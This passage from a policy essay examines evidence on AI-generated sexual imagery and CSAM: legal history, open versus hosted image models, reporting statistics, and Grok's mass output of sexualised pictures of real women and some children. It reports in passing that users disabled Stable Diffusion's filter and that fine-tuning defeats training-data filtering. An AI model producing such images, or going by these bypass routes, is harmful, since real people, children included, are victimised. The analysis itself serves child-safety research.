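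The 42 per cent includes everyone who gave any answer other than "never". Seeking contact online can be the start of grooming or blackmail, but it is not itself a contact offence, and the survey was designed not to ask for details of crimes. The number therefore can't be compared directly with the Swiss figure.

The respondents were also unrepresentative. The analysis included only 1.4 per cent of the 108,330 people who opened the survey, and the survey's title, "Help us to help you", may have attracted people who were worried about their behaviour. By contrast, in an earlier internet survey of men who described themselves as sexually attracted to boys, 84.5 per cent said that CSAM rarely or never increased their desire for sexual acts with minors, according to Endrass and colleagues. Those men had an obvious interest in presenting CSAM as harmless.

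Insoll and colleagues found that people who viewed CSAM more often were more likely to report seeking contact with children. This pattern would appear if viewing led people to seek contact, but also if a strong sexual interest in children led to both. Respondents reported what they had done after viewing CSAM, but the survey did not establish how often they would have done it without viewing CSAM, or which of them had already abused a child before they first saw any.

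Newer surveys have similar limits. *Viewing of child sexual abuse material is often preceded by habitual consumption* (2024) reports that CSAM users surveyed in a project involving the University of Eastern Finland had often watched adult pornography habitually first. This is compatible with escalation, but most habitual viewers of adult pornography may never look for CSAM, and a survey of those who did cannot show how many did not. Forensic Magazine's *Child Sexual Abuse Material Often Associated with Other Forms of Violence* describes another survey, in which many respondents said they had continued offending after being charged. This is further reason to distrust low reoffending rates based on police records.

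These studies of individual users do not settle whether synthetic images reduce or increase abuse. Endrass's results suggest that most CSAM users do not soon commit a contact offence that police detect, while Insoll's suggest that users do not generally limit themselves to images. Neither study included a group that switched to synthetic material, and both sets of data were collected before the image generators of 2022.

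### When virtual images became a defence

A 2002 Supreme Court ruling briefly made some synthetic CSAM legal in the United States. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 had banned computer-generated images that appeared to show minors. A trade association for the adult film industry challenged the law, and the Court struck down the relevant parts in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the Act prohibited speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production".

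Photographs of real abuse remained illegal after the ruling, but people charged with possessing them could now claim that the pictures were virtual. In findings attached to its next law, the PROTECT Act of 2003, and quoted in The Critic, Congress reported that defendants had raised this argument "almost universally" and that prosecutors in nearly every case had to look for evidence that the child was real. It also found that some of these defences had succeeded, and that prosecutors had brought significantly fewer cases because each one required so much more work.

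These findings are not neutral research, since Congress was explaining why it wanted a new law. But the mechanism is easy to follow. Suppose that investigators have 20,000 hours a year for possession cases and each takes 20 hours, so they can bring 1,000. If they need another 20 hours to prove that a real child is in the pictures, they can bring only

20,000 / 40 = 500.

Recorded cases fall by half, although just as many people possess CSAM.

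Recorded abuse could fall too. Police sometimes discover that a man has abused a child only because they search his home for images. If one investigation in 20 uncovers such a case, police who cut their investigations from 1,000 to 500 a year will find 25 cases instead of 50. A researcher who saw recorded child abuse decline after virtual images became legal might conclude that the images had replaced abuse, when police were missing 25 more abusers every year.

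Substitution can hardly have caused the drop in American prosecutions, because realistic synthetic images of children were still rare in 2002. The mere possibility that an image was synthetic was enough to change the number of cases. Today such images are common. Banning them removes the legal defence, but police still have to find out whether there is a child to rescue.

### American law since the PROTECT Act

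The PROTECT Act restored much of the ban in a narrower form. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that it is now illegal to make or distribute synthetic CSAM under federal law and in most states. Federal law prohibits possession only if an image depicts an identifiable real child, is indistinguishable from a picture of a real child, or is obscene.

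Under the Supreme Court's test for obscenity, set out in *Miller v. California* (1973), a court asks whether an average person applying community standards would find that the work appeals to prurient interest, whether it is patently offensive, and whether it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Nobody can settle these questions from the image alone, and *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) warns that the Constitution limits how far prosecutors can go. England and Wales have a broader rule that makes possessing synthetic CSAM an offence even if it is plainly not a photograph.

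The case of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, was an early test of how the American rules apply to generative AI. In May 2024 the authorities announced his arrest on charges of producing, distributing and possessing AI-generated sexual images of minors, and of sending some to a minor. Investigators said they had found more than 13,000 AI images on his laptop, many showing children in sexual situations, and that he had used Stable Diffusion with add-ons made by other users. If he did send images to a minor, synthetic material reached a real child, though one case cannot show how often that happens.

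In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the possession charge but let the others stand, and the government appealed. The judge relied on *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 Supreme Court ruling that protects the possession of obscene material at home. Under his reasoning, an American may keep obscene images of entirely fictional children, even though making them or sending them to anyone would be a crime. Czech law made a similar distinction until October 2007, but it also let people keep pictures of real children.

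## The open release of image and video generators since 2022

Stable Diffusion, the program that investigators say Anderegg used, came out in August 2022. Four months earlier, OpenAI had released DALL-E 2, which could also turn a written description into a realistic picture, but it kept the model on its own computers. The two releases look like a natural experiment on access, because similar technology reached the public in the same year and a provider stayed in control of only one version.

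### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI removed explicit images from DALL-E 2's training data, blocked requests for explicit content or named celebrities, checked the generated images, and suspended suspicious accounts. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, published its model's weights with a licence and a filter for explicit images, but users could switch the filter off because it ran on their own machines. The model's training data came from LAION-5B, a large collection of images from the web that included a good deal of pornography and some child sexual abuse material.

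In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared what followed the releases of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Researchers had got some explicit pictures out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had used it to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) on a large scale. Versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making NCII at scale, and within months communities had formed to share them. The research company Graphika found that 34 providers of synthetic NCII drew more than 24 million visitors to their websites in September 2023.

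DALL-E 2 was hosted and filtered, while Stable Diffusion had open weights and almost no effective safeguards, so the striking contrast in outcomes does not show which difference mattered. Hosting alone does not prevent abuse, since the hosted model Grok was widely misused in late 2025.

After Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022, anyone who wanted a fake nude had little reason to try to get around OpenAI's filters. Some people who would otherwise have tried to misuse DALL-E 2 probably used Stable Diffusion instead, which makes OpenAI's hosted model look safer than it would have been on its own.

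Outsiders can also see misuse of Stable Diffusion more easily than misuse of DALL-E 2, because hobbyists publish and label their versions of Stable Diffusion, whereas only OpenAI has the records of what people asked DALL-E 2 for. Still, if DALL-E 2 had been useful for making non-consensual intimate imagery, people on the relevant forums would have recommended it to each other, so the lack of evidence that they did is some reason to think it was not useful for this.

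Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, trace synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) to December 2017, when Reddit users put the faces of famous women on nude bodies. An app from 2019 that "undressed" photographs of women had more than 95,000 active users. As in Denmark, access had been growing for years before the date a before-and-after comparison would use, in this case 2022.

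### A filtered model with open weights

A third release, Stable Diffusion 2.0, helps to separate filtering from hosting because Stability AI changed the filtering but again published the weights openly. The company filtered adult content out of the training data for this model, which it released in November 2022. Users complained, and the company appears to have gone back to training on such content for its next model, SDXL, which it released in July 2023, also with open weights.

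Kamachee and colleagues counted the results on Civitai, the most popular site for sharing fine-tuned models that make sexual content.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content filtered from training data | No | Yes | Apparently not |
| Hits for three sexual search terms | Over 179,000 | 128 | Over 300,000 |
| Fine-tuned models tagged as sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
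| Sexual models for each ordinary one | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The collapse in the middle column is the best evidence that filtering matters, but the raw counts exaggerate it. The ratios in the last row imply the number of ordinary models built on each version:

37,075 / 0.49 ≈ 75,700 and 186 / 0.20 = 930.

Hobbyists dropped version 2 for nearly everything, so ordinary models were also about 99 per cent fewer. Some hobbyists complained that it was poor at celebrities and artists' styles too. The ratio of sexual to ordinary models is a fairer measure, and it was 59 per cent lower than for version 1. But the ratio could understate the filter's effect. One user wrote that people had abandoned version 2 because it could not make sexual images, and if so, the filter also drove away people who would have made ordinary pictures with it.

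The filter also applied only to the new model, and anyone who preferred version 1 could keep using it. The figures therefore show that filtering reduced sexual use of the new model, but not that it reduced sexual use overall.

Laboratory results are less encouraging. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested a different filter, which removes pictures of children. They trained image models on filtered data and checked whether the models could still generate a child wearing glasses, a legal stand-in for CSAM. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94 per cent of the pictures of children, so if a dataset contained 50 million such pictures, 3 million would remain after filtering.

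The filtered models could still produce the stand-in, though it took a few more attempts and the children looked at least six years older. Further training removed this protection, and the researchers showed that it could do so even with a perfect filter. They concluded that filtering out children gives "no protection to open-weight models". Filtering also made the models worse at harmless subjects such as playgrounds.

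Removing only the CSAM from a dataset would achieve even less, because a model can combine things that never appeared together in its training data. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which models trained on separate pictures of blond people and of people in glasses could generate pictures of blond people in glasses.

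These findings are compatible with what happened on Civitai, because Creţu and her co-authors asked what a determined and competent person could do, while the Civitai figures reflect what thousands of hobbyists bothered to do. A filter that a skilled person can undo may still stop someone less skilled or less determined, at least until someone shares a version of the model without it.

### What open weights add

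When OpenAI finds a flaw in a hosted model, it can fix the model for everyone that day. Stability AI could not do this with Stable Diffusion 1, and once users had removed the model's safeguards, nobody else could restore them.

Mai and colleagues explain that once people download a model, its developer also has only indirect signals of how they use it, such as the number of downloads, the altered versions people share and the pictures that appear online. Users can falsify many of these signals, and the signals disappear when people move to private channels. Some developers ask for contact details before a download, which records who has the model but not how they use it.

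Users of an open model can also share their improvements. Fine-tuning often produces a small add-on file that people share separately from the model. A study that Mai and her co-authors cite found 35,000 such variants on public sites, all capable of making non-consensual images of individuals. Making a variant takes some skill and time, but using a downloaded one takes much less.

Finally, an open model can become more capable after its release. Early misuse of Stable Diffusion mostly targeted celebrities, whose images were in its training data. In September 2022, a month after the release, researchers published DreamBooth, a technique for training an image model to depict a particular person from a few photographs. Anyone who had posted pictures online could then become a target. Even a thorough safety test in August could have missed this risk, because the technique was not yet public.

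Websites that host models can limit access to some extent, but they cannot recall copies that users have already downloaded. In May 2025 Civitai, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, banned models designed to imitate real people. The news site 404 Media called this a "major blow" to the makers of AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery. But users had saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, a much larger general-purpose site, where some stayed available for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

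### Which models people use for sexual video

The same pattern began with video generators in 2025. Kamachee and colleagues chose ten families of open video models, each downloaded more than 10,000 times a month from Hugging Face. They searched for each name in three ordinary and three adult subreddits (discussion groups on Reddit), on Civitai, and on a site that preserves models Civitai might remove. The table shows each family's share of the hits.

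| Model family | Ordinary subreddits | Adult subreddits | Ordinary models on Civitai and archive | Sexual models on Civitai and archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8% | 40.1% | 41.2% | 62.0% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7% | 6.0% | 23.7% | 15.9% |
| LTX-Video | 10.9% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| Mochi 1 | 4.4% | 0.2% | 13.6% | 0.7% |
| Five others | 36.4% | 7.7% | 10.2% | 7.8% |

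Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion together account for 86 per cent of the hits in the adult subreddits. Stable Video Diffusion is slightly ahead there, but it is older and has had longer to accumulate posts. Wan is far ahead among sexual models on Civitai and the archive.

Wan made up 94 per cent of the sexual videos on Civitai, but also 91 per cent of the ordinary ones, because it was the model most people used there. A large share of sexual videos therefore does not by itself show that a model is especially suited to sexual content. The researchers name four model families as disproportionately used for sexual content: Wan, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video. Only Wan had a larger share of sexual than of ordinary content on every measure. LTX-Video's share of sexual models on Civitai and the archive was more than twice its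 share of ordinary ones, but its share in adult subreddits was only a twenty-fifth of its share in ordinary ones.

The figures are even less informative about NCII. Kamachee and his co-authors did not look for NCII, for legal and ethical reasons. They assumed that people make it with the same models they use for sexual content in general, which is plausible, since the same abilities serve both purposes. But the count includes videos of invented adults, which harm nobody depicted in them, and misses videos of real people that are made at home and never posted. A post can also mention a model without containing any video, and short names such as "Wan" can match unrelated text. The shares also leave out hosted models, so they cannot show how much sexual video comes from open ones.

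The data don't support attributing the differences between models to the developers' safeguards. Alibaba's report on Wan contains one sentence about filtering out inappropriate training data, which is more than most of the other developers reported, yet Wan leads the table. Mochi's developers reported no safeguards, and hardly anyone seems to use it for sexual content. Filtering may still have made a difference, but the published reports contain too little detail to show it. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply.

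### Why a generator is not a magazine

A person who uses an image generator is a producer of pictures as well as a consumer. A customer at a Danish kiosk in 1969 could only choose among pictures that other people had already taken and printed. A generator makes a new picture each time someone asks, and the picture can show a particular real person who never posed for it.

Image generators change how harm grows with use. If a magazine pays 20 people to pose and sells 50,000 copies, tripling its sales still leaves only 20 people in the pictures. But if 50,000 people each use a generator to undress a different acquaintance, there are 50,000 victims, and tripling the number of users raises that to 150,000. Strange Petersen could worry about the people in the pictures separately from the buyers, but people who use a generator this way create the victims themselves.

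Kutchinsky's figures would not include these victims. The count for every offence he tracked could stay flat even if thousands of boys made fake nudes of their classmates.

Adding the new offences to the list would help only in part. England and Wales did not make it a crime to create intimate images of an adult without consent until 2025, and American federal law covers distributing such images but not making them. The number of unreported offences is also likely to be enormous, since victims can't report pictures they don't know exist.

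Kale and colleagues cite a Thorn survey in which one in 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had been the victim of a deepfake nude. About 21 million Americans are that age, so this would mean over a million victims. Yet *Generative AI (GAI)*, a page from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, puts the number of identified direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025 at just over 275. Not every fake nude meets the legal definition of CSAM, and teenagers may be mistaken about how a picture was made, but these differences cannot account for the whole gap.

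### Reports to the CyberTipline

The most often quoted numbers come from NCMEC's CyberTipline, to which American online companies must report suspected CSAM. Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. If read as a count of synthetic images, the reports show a more than 300-fold increase in two years.

Amazon filed about 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. It had scanned pictures and videos from the public web before using them to train its models, and it reported any that it suspected were CSAM. These reports therefore concerned potential training data rather than model output. After a human review, Amazon concluded that 99.6 per cent of the 1,098,047 suspected items were false positives. It confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

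Nearly 80 per cent of the "generative AI" reports from the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated CSAM, according to Techdirt, a technology news site. Many people had misread the figures before this came out. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University, partly blamed NCMEC's reporting form, which gave companies a single box to tick for both old photographs found in training data and new synthetic images. Even specialists made the mistake. Kale and his co-authors, three of whom work for Thorn, cite 440,000 reports of "AI-generated material" for those six months.

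NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the 2025 reports that did not come from Amazon's scan.

| What the report was about | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file and asking for CSAM in words | Over 30,000 |
| Users altering CSAM files with AI, without a written request | Over 145,000 |
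| Other uses, such as grooming in chats | 3,000 |
| AI involved, but unclear how | Over 133,000 |

Without Amazon's reports, the total is about 400,000, which is six times the 2024 figure rather than 22 times. Only about one in 200 of the original 1.5 million reports concerned a user making or possessing AI-generated CSAM. Adding the attempts and the altered files brings the number to 182,000, which is still a great deal of abuse. No such breakdown has been published for 2024, so the growth rate of these reports is unknown.

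Some of the growth also reflects better recording. NCMEC began to track such reports in January 2023, but its form had no option for marking a file as AI-generated until that October. Companies have been slow to use it. Between 2023 and 2025 they marked just over 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's own staff identified more than 158,000. If companies labeled files as thoroughly as NCMEC does, their figure could rise 14-fold even if the number of AI-generated files stayed the same.

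The count is also a poor measure of how much people misuse open-weight models. A company can report only what passes through its own systems, so the attempts and alterations in the table must come largely from hosted services. When someone runs an open model at home, no company sees the request, and a report follows only if the person uploads the result. A hosted service that monitors its users carefully may therefore generate more reports than an open model that people misuse more often.

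### What the Internet Watch Foundation found

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation whose analysts search for CSAM online, counts pictures and videos that they have actually looked at. This avoids Amazon's problem. But its best-known statistic, a 26,362 per cent rise in realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse, has a very small base. According to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), analysts found 13 such videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025:

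(3,440 − 13) / 13 = 263.6.

The IWF later raised the 2025 figure by three videos to 3,443, which brought the increase to 26,385 per cent. This percentage is useless as a measure of how fast the material grew, because it depends so heavily on the small number of videos found in 2024. If analysts had found 20 videos that year, the increase would have been about 17,000 per cent, and if they had found eight, it would have been about 43,000 per cent.

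The growth is hard to doubt, because better detection could explain all of it only if the analysts had become about 265 times as good at finding such videos in one year. The timing also fits, since capable video generators became widely available in 2025.

The number of still images, unlike that of videos, fell in 2025. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 images and videos for that year, only 14 per cent more than in 2024. Subtracting the videos leaves about 7,030 still images in 2024 and 4,586 in 2025, a fall of more than a third. The number then rose sharply. The IWF assessed 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, which Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, compares with 4,512 in the whole of 2025.

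| Period | AI still images | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,030 | 586 |
| 2025 | 4,512 | 376 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | 1,052 |

The monthly rate in 2026 was 2.8 times that of 2025, but only 1.8 times that of 2024. Offenders may have switched from stills to videos in 2025 and then made more of both. The analysts may equally well have spent more of 2025 on videos, or come across one large collection in 2026. The counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

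As with police statistics, the number that analysts record depends on more than the amount of material. If M is the amount in circulation, f the share that analysts come across and g the share of those items that they recognise as synthetic, the count is

N = f × g × M.

The number of AI images that analysts count can rise even if the number in circulation stays the same. Suppose 10,000 images are in circulation, and analysts see 10 per cent of them and recognise 90 per cent of what they see. They will count 900. If better search tools let them see 20 per cent the next year, but more realistic images mean they recognise only 60 per cent of those, they will count 1,200, a third more.

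Analysts used to identify AI images by an overly polished look, but in 2025 they found that this no longer worked, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. As generators improve, more of their output will be counted as ordinary photographs, so official statistics would understate the growth in AI material.

Reports from victims come closer to measuring harm. British children can ask Report Remove to block sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports about images that the children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. That is about double the monthly rate. Some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software, and more children may have heard of the service, but each report involves a real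 child who was distressed enough to ask for help.

### The case for openness

None of this shows that open weights do more harm than good. Kamachee and colleagues take the misuse seriously, but they also list two large benefits of open models, which keep a few companies from controlling the technology and let outsiders study how to make it safer.

Training data illustrates the second benefit. LAION-5B was public, so a researcher could examine it and found in December 2023 that it contained CSAM. Its makers released a cleaned version the following August. Amazon's training data is private, and when the company reported its suspicious files, child-safety officials complained that it had not said where they came from (Bloomberg Government, *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data*, 2026). The delay with LAION-5B still did harm, because developers had trained models on the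 original collection for more than two years.

There is also a free-speech argument against filtering. Adults may want to make sexual pictures of invented people or of themselves, and the law in some countries probably protects this. A model needs the same abilities to make these pictures as to make NCII, so a filter that removes the ability to make NCII also prevents lawful uses. Anyone who recommends filtering should admit this.

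A more pragmatic argument is that restraint is now pointless because Stable Diffusion 1 and Wan are already on many thousands of computers, so a developer who carefully filters the next model would only inconvenience its lawful users. Kamachee and his co-authors reply that small obstacles still deter many people. They cite research in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, even though determined people could still find free copies. They add that many of those who make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) are teenagers with little technical skill.

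The reply is persuasive about teenagers, but the piracy comparison has a weakness. A teenager who wants a fake nude image of a classmate usually uses a website or app built on somebody else's installed model, rather than installing one himself. The app maker can serve millions of visitors with a single unfiltered model, so filtering the next model will not make the app harder to use. Filtering could matter more in the long run, as old models look dated and app makers want better ones.

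However, the apps depend on other businesses. Ding and colleagues identify 11 kinds of technology that support AI-generated NCII, including app stores, search engines, advertising networks and payment companies. Apps that charge for pictures need a way to take payment, and pressure from payment companies helped bring about Civitai's ban on models of real people. Lawmakers can act on these businesses without restricting open weights, but this will not stop someone who makes the pictures at home without paying anyone.

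## Hosted systems and new laws: Grok, ChatGPT and the Take It Down Act

The owner of a hosted model can switch off a feature for a month to see what changes, which Stability AI could not have done with Stable Diffusion 1. The owner also knows exactly when a feature went live, and its logs can include requests that the model refused. Kutchinsky had legal dates and a rough count of shops, whereas the owner of a hosted model can also supply the amount of use before and after a change. If the company later reverses the change, researchers can check whether use returns to its old level, since coincidence is much less likely to produce a rise and a matching fall than a rise alone.

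However, the company owns the logs, and outsiders see only what it shows them or what users make public. People who lose access can also switch to a rival service or an open model, so a fall on one service may not mean a fall overall.

### Three million images in eleven days

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Anyone on X can mention Grok under a post and get a public reply, which may include a picture. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that someone who wanted a fake nude used to have to find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the picture and post it somewhere. On X, a short reply under a woman's own photograph replaced all four steps.

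The dates below come from The Independent, from *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, and from *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), by the New York Times reporters Conger, Freedman and Thompson. The accounts differ by a day on the date of each restriction.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Grok's own website gains a "spicy" mode that allows nudity |
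| 29 December 2025 | X offers users a feature for altering real photographs |
| 31 December 2025 | Musk posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini |
| 8 or 9 January 2026 | X limits Grok's image-making there to paying users |
| 14 or 15 January 2026 | X says Grok's account will no longer put real people into revealing clothing |

The best-known estimate of what followed comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over 11 days from 29 December, and had an AI tool classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the results: 12,995 sexualised images, or 65 per cent, of which 101 probably showed children. Each sampled image stands for about 231 others, so

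12,995 × 231 ≈ 3.0 million and 101 × 231 ≈ 23,300.

The first number has a sampling error of about 1 per cent either way. The estimate for children is based on only 101 pictures, so it could reasonably be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000, even if the tool classified every picture correctly.

The definition matters more than the sampling. The CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, as well as sexual poses and fluids. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would therefore count. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the CCDH did not examine users' prompts, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones. Three million is an estimate of all sexualised images, and the number of non-consensual ones must be lower by an unknown amount.

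Using a narrower measure, Conger and her colleagues estimated that at least 41 per cent of Grok's images, or 1.8 million in nine days, were sexualised pictures of women. They used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images from the first week of January and another to identify sexual images, then checked a selection by hand.

They also include a figure from before the surge, which the CCDH's sample lacks. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, a 14-fold increase. The earlier period includes two days on which the editing feature was already available. Musk promoted the feature so soon after its release that nobody outside X can say how much of the increase came from the feature itself and how much from his post. According to AI Forensics, requests to undress people had also been growing throughout December,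 so here too access had begun to widen before the obvious starting date.

Even so, the surge is good evidence about marginal risk. Apps for undressing women had existed since 2019, and anyone who badly wanted such a picture could already get one. Most of the people who made them on X in January had presumably not bothered before. Putting a free tool on a site people already used, next to the photographs, seems to have produced a great deal of abuse that the existing tools had not.

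### What the January limits changed

AI Forensics has the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement. In a sample of 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January, 53 per cent showed people in minimal attire, and 81 per cent of those people were women. On 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10 per cent of images showed people in minimal attire.

The number of such images probably fell further than the share did. Before X introduced the paywall, verified users accounted for 22 per cent of the images, and afterwards for practically all of them. Suppose that Grok had been making 100 images an hour, 53 of them revealing, and that subscribers carried on at the same pace while nobody new signed up. Grok would then make 22 images an hour, at most 2 of them revealing, so the number of revealing images would fall by about 96 per cent. New subscriptions would make the fall smaller.

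It is less clear which restriction caused the drop. The share had already fallen by the time X announced its ban on undressing real people. X may have tightened its filters a few days before the announcement, or the users who left because of the paywall may have been the ones most interested in bikini images. The craze may also have been fading on its own. The figures are consistent with any combination of these three explanations.

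The limits also covered only part of the service. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual content in private. OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) summarises Reuters investigations that found Grok was still producing sexualised images of people without their consent after the new rules. A user blocked on X could switch to the app or website, where no outside researcher could count what he made.

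Police figures include very little of this. Irish police had about 200 investigations into Grok images by mid-January and 244 by early March. The smaller increase after the restrictions might mean there were fewer offences, but it might equally mean that people who noticed a picture of themselves complained while the story was in the news.

### A sample that begins after the restrictions

Fontana and his co-authors made the most careful study of Grok's images, but it starts too late to evaluate the restrictions. They ran ten accounts that checked Grok's public replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They collected about 2 million conversations, 51,477 of which contained an image made by Grok, and could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of those.

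An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases in which a user asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok complied. One of the researchers reviewed every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of the total. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding those lowers the figure to 2.94 per cent. The two percentages differ because of doubt about consent, so the gap between them is not a margin of error.

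The pictures that the researchers could not retrieve are a larger source of uncertainty. There were 1,436 such conversations, nearly as many as the confirmed cases. If X had removed all of them for being abusive, the true rate would be

(1,526 + 1,436) / 51,477 = 5.8 per cent.

That is an extreme assumption, since people delete posts for all sorts of reasons, but the missing conversations are probably not typical ones.

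The confirmed cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases. This is encouraging in one respect, because a company that can see who is making each request could cut the total considerably by suspending those nine accounts.

About 81 per cent of the targets looked feminine. Fontana and colleagues classed 22.7 per cent of targets as private individuals, compared with 25.1 per cent as content creators and 23.9 per cent as celebrities. These shares are unreliable because the AI model that assigned the roles matched human judgement only 52 per cent of the time, and the human annotators often disagreed among themselves. The researchers regard 22.7 per cent as conservative, since some people in the other groups may have been private individuals. But the model could also have wrongly labelled other people as private individuals, so it is safer to say only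 that many targets were not famous.

The CCDH's 65 per cent and the 3 per cent from Fontana and colleagues cannot show that the restrictions removed 95 per cent of the abuse, because they measure different things. The CCDH counted single images of anyone in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues counted conversations in which someone explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and got it. Nobody measured the early January rate by the second definition, and it might have been 30 per cent or 5 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the rate rose, fell or stayed the same.

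The percentage of images that are abusive also doesn't measure how many there are. Grok was making nearly 490,000 images a day at the height of the craze. If the paywall had cut that to 100,000 and the abusive share had stayed at 3 per cent, the number of abusive images would have dropped from about 14,700 a day to 3,000.

X could settle most of this with daily counts of requests, refusals and images from November 2025 to March 2026. It would need to split the counts by country, by paying and free accounts, and by whether the person used X or the separate app. Researchers could then classify a random sample from each day using one definition.

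With such data, researchers could compare groups that the January limits affected differently. Free users lost access on 9 January, while paying users kept it. If sexual requests fell just as fast among paying users that week, the craze was fading anyway. X tightened its rules on 14 January but the app's rules did not change, so if requests rose in the app by as much as they fell on X, people had merely moved. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok around the same time and restored it within weeks, so researchers could also test what happens when access is removed and then returned.

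Fontana's team asked X for data in late 2025 under the Digital Services Act, a European law that lets researchers request public platform data, but X declined. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, another non-profit. The European Commission has ordered X to keep its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, so the records should exist for now.

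### Erotica in ChatGPT

The images on X harmed the people in them, so they are a poor counterpart to Denmark's legalisation of written pornography. Erotic fiction about invented adults is a much closer one, because it is legal in most places, it depicts no real person, and often only a company's rule prevents a chatbot from writing it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would get an "adult mode". Parameter reports that the mode was to offer sexually explicit text to adults who passed an age check, while explicit pictures, audio and video would remain off limits. OpenAI first planned to launch it in December 2025, then postponed it until early 2026. OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

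The company's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the idea. Danish kiosk owners could see their customers, whereas the company would have relied on an age check that took minors for adults in about 12 per cent of cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* puts the number of underage users at 100 million a week, so as many as 12 million of them might have got through if they had all tried.

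Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (September 2026) reported that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and that the adult-content project had no launch date. There was no sign of a launch by early December.

OpenAI says it wants long-term research on how intimate conversations with AI affect people before it decides, and Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) mentions the lack of hard data as a reason. Denmark's parliament did the reverse, changing the law first and expecting the authorities to watch what happened. OpenAI's caution is reasonable, given how badly the age check performed. But some effects will show up only once people use the feature, and OpenAI could learn about them from a small trial, since it can switch the feature off again.

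If OpenAI allowed erotica, it could use its logs to measure how much people used each week and whether demand faded once the novelty wore off, as Thestrup had hoped. It could also count how many people had asked for erotica while ChatGPT still refused.

A staged launch could also test one form of escalation. Suppose that OpenAI gave access to a million randomly chosen adults and made another million wait, and that over the next month 260 people in the first group asked for sexual material about children, compared with 200 in the second. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 21, so a gap of 60 would be unlikely to be due to chance. It might only mean that people become bolder with a chatbot that seems permissive. Still, it would be better evidence than a national crime rate, because the two groups would differ only in their access.

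Sex crimes themselves would be much harder to study. Suppose a country records 10,000 sexual offences a year, that 2 per cent of the people who would commit them use the new feature, and that it changes their offending by a tenth in either direction. Then the total changes by

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 20 offences,

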